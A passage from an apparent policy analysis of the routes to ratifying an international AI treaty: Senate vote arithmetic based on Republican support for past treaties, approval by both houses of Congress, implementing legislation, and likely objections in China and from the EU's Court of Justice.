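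Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, including two independents who caucus with them, according to Hanson (2026) in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. Democrats would therefore need 11 of the 44 Republicans, plus one more for every Democrat who voted no.

Applying the Republican support for earlier treaties to the new Senate gives a rough idea of how hard ratification would be. The vote totals assume that every Democrat votes yes.

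| Earlier treaty | Republicans in favour | Equivalent among 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 53 per cent | 23 | 79 |
| New START, 2010 | 33 per cent of those voting | 15 | 71 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 17 per cent | 8 | 64 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 7 per cent | 3 | 59 |

An AI treaty would therefore need more Republican support than the disability convention won, but less than New START won. Democratic presidents submitted all four of those treaties to the Senate. A treaty submitted by Trump would have a better chance, since Republicans have been less hostile to international bodies under presidents of their own party and many would hesitate to oppose him. The model by Kreps and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because doubtful senators would learn more from the endorsement of a president known for distrusting such bodies than from that of a longtime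 supporter.

If Trump does not change his mind, these 56 seats may matter little. Voters will fill about a third of the Senate's seats in November 2028, and the winners will take office before the next president does on 20 January 2029.

### A vote in both houses

Approval by both houses would need fewer Republican senators than Senate approval of a treaty. With 56 Democrats in favour, four Republicans would be enough to reach the 60 votes normally needed to end a Senate debate, though the House would also have to agree. Congress could first pass a law extending fast-track rules to AI agreements, which would lower the Senate threshold to a simple majority.

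Even if the agreement were approved as a treaty, the House would still have to vote, because the inspections would need implementing legislation on warrants, reporting and the regulator's powers. Putting this legislation in the same bill as the approval would avoid the delay that followed ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The legal case for this route is strongest if the agreement covers commercial models, which fall within Congress's power over commerce. Limits on military AI would give opponents a better argument that the agreement needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though the 1961 law on armaments allows approval by an ordinary act of Congress. This route needs fewer Republican votes, but Trump would still have to negotiate the agreement and sign the bill.

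### Approval in Beijing and Brussels

In China, the Communist Party leadership would decide whether to ratify. China admits chemical weapons inspectors, so it does not oppose all foreign inspection. It might object more to outside control of hardware. In September its commerce ministry accused the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power", according to Common Dreams. China would probably demand the same exclusion for military sites that the Senate would want, and these exclusions would make it harder for each government to check the other's promises.

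The European Union could easily accept the reporting duty, because its AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Parliament would have to consent to the treaty. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so each of them would probably have to ratify the provisions on classified sites.

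The EU's Court of Justice could also object. In 2014 it blocked a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the agreement threatened the court's authority over EU law. Opponents of the AI treaty could argue that an agency able to overrule decisions under the AI Act would also threaten that authority.
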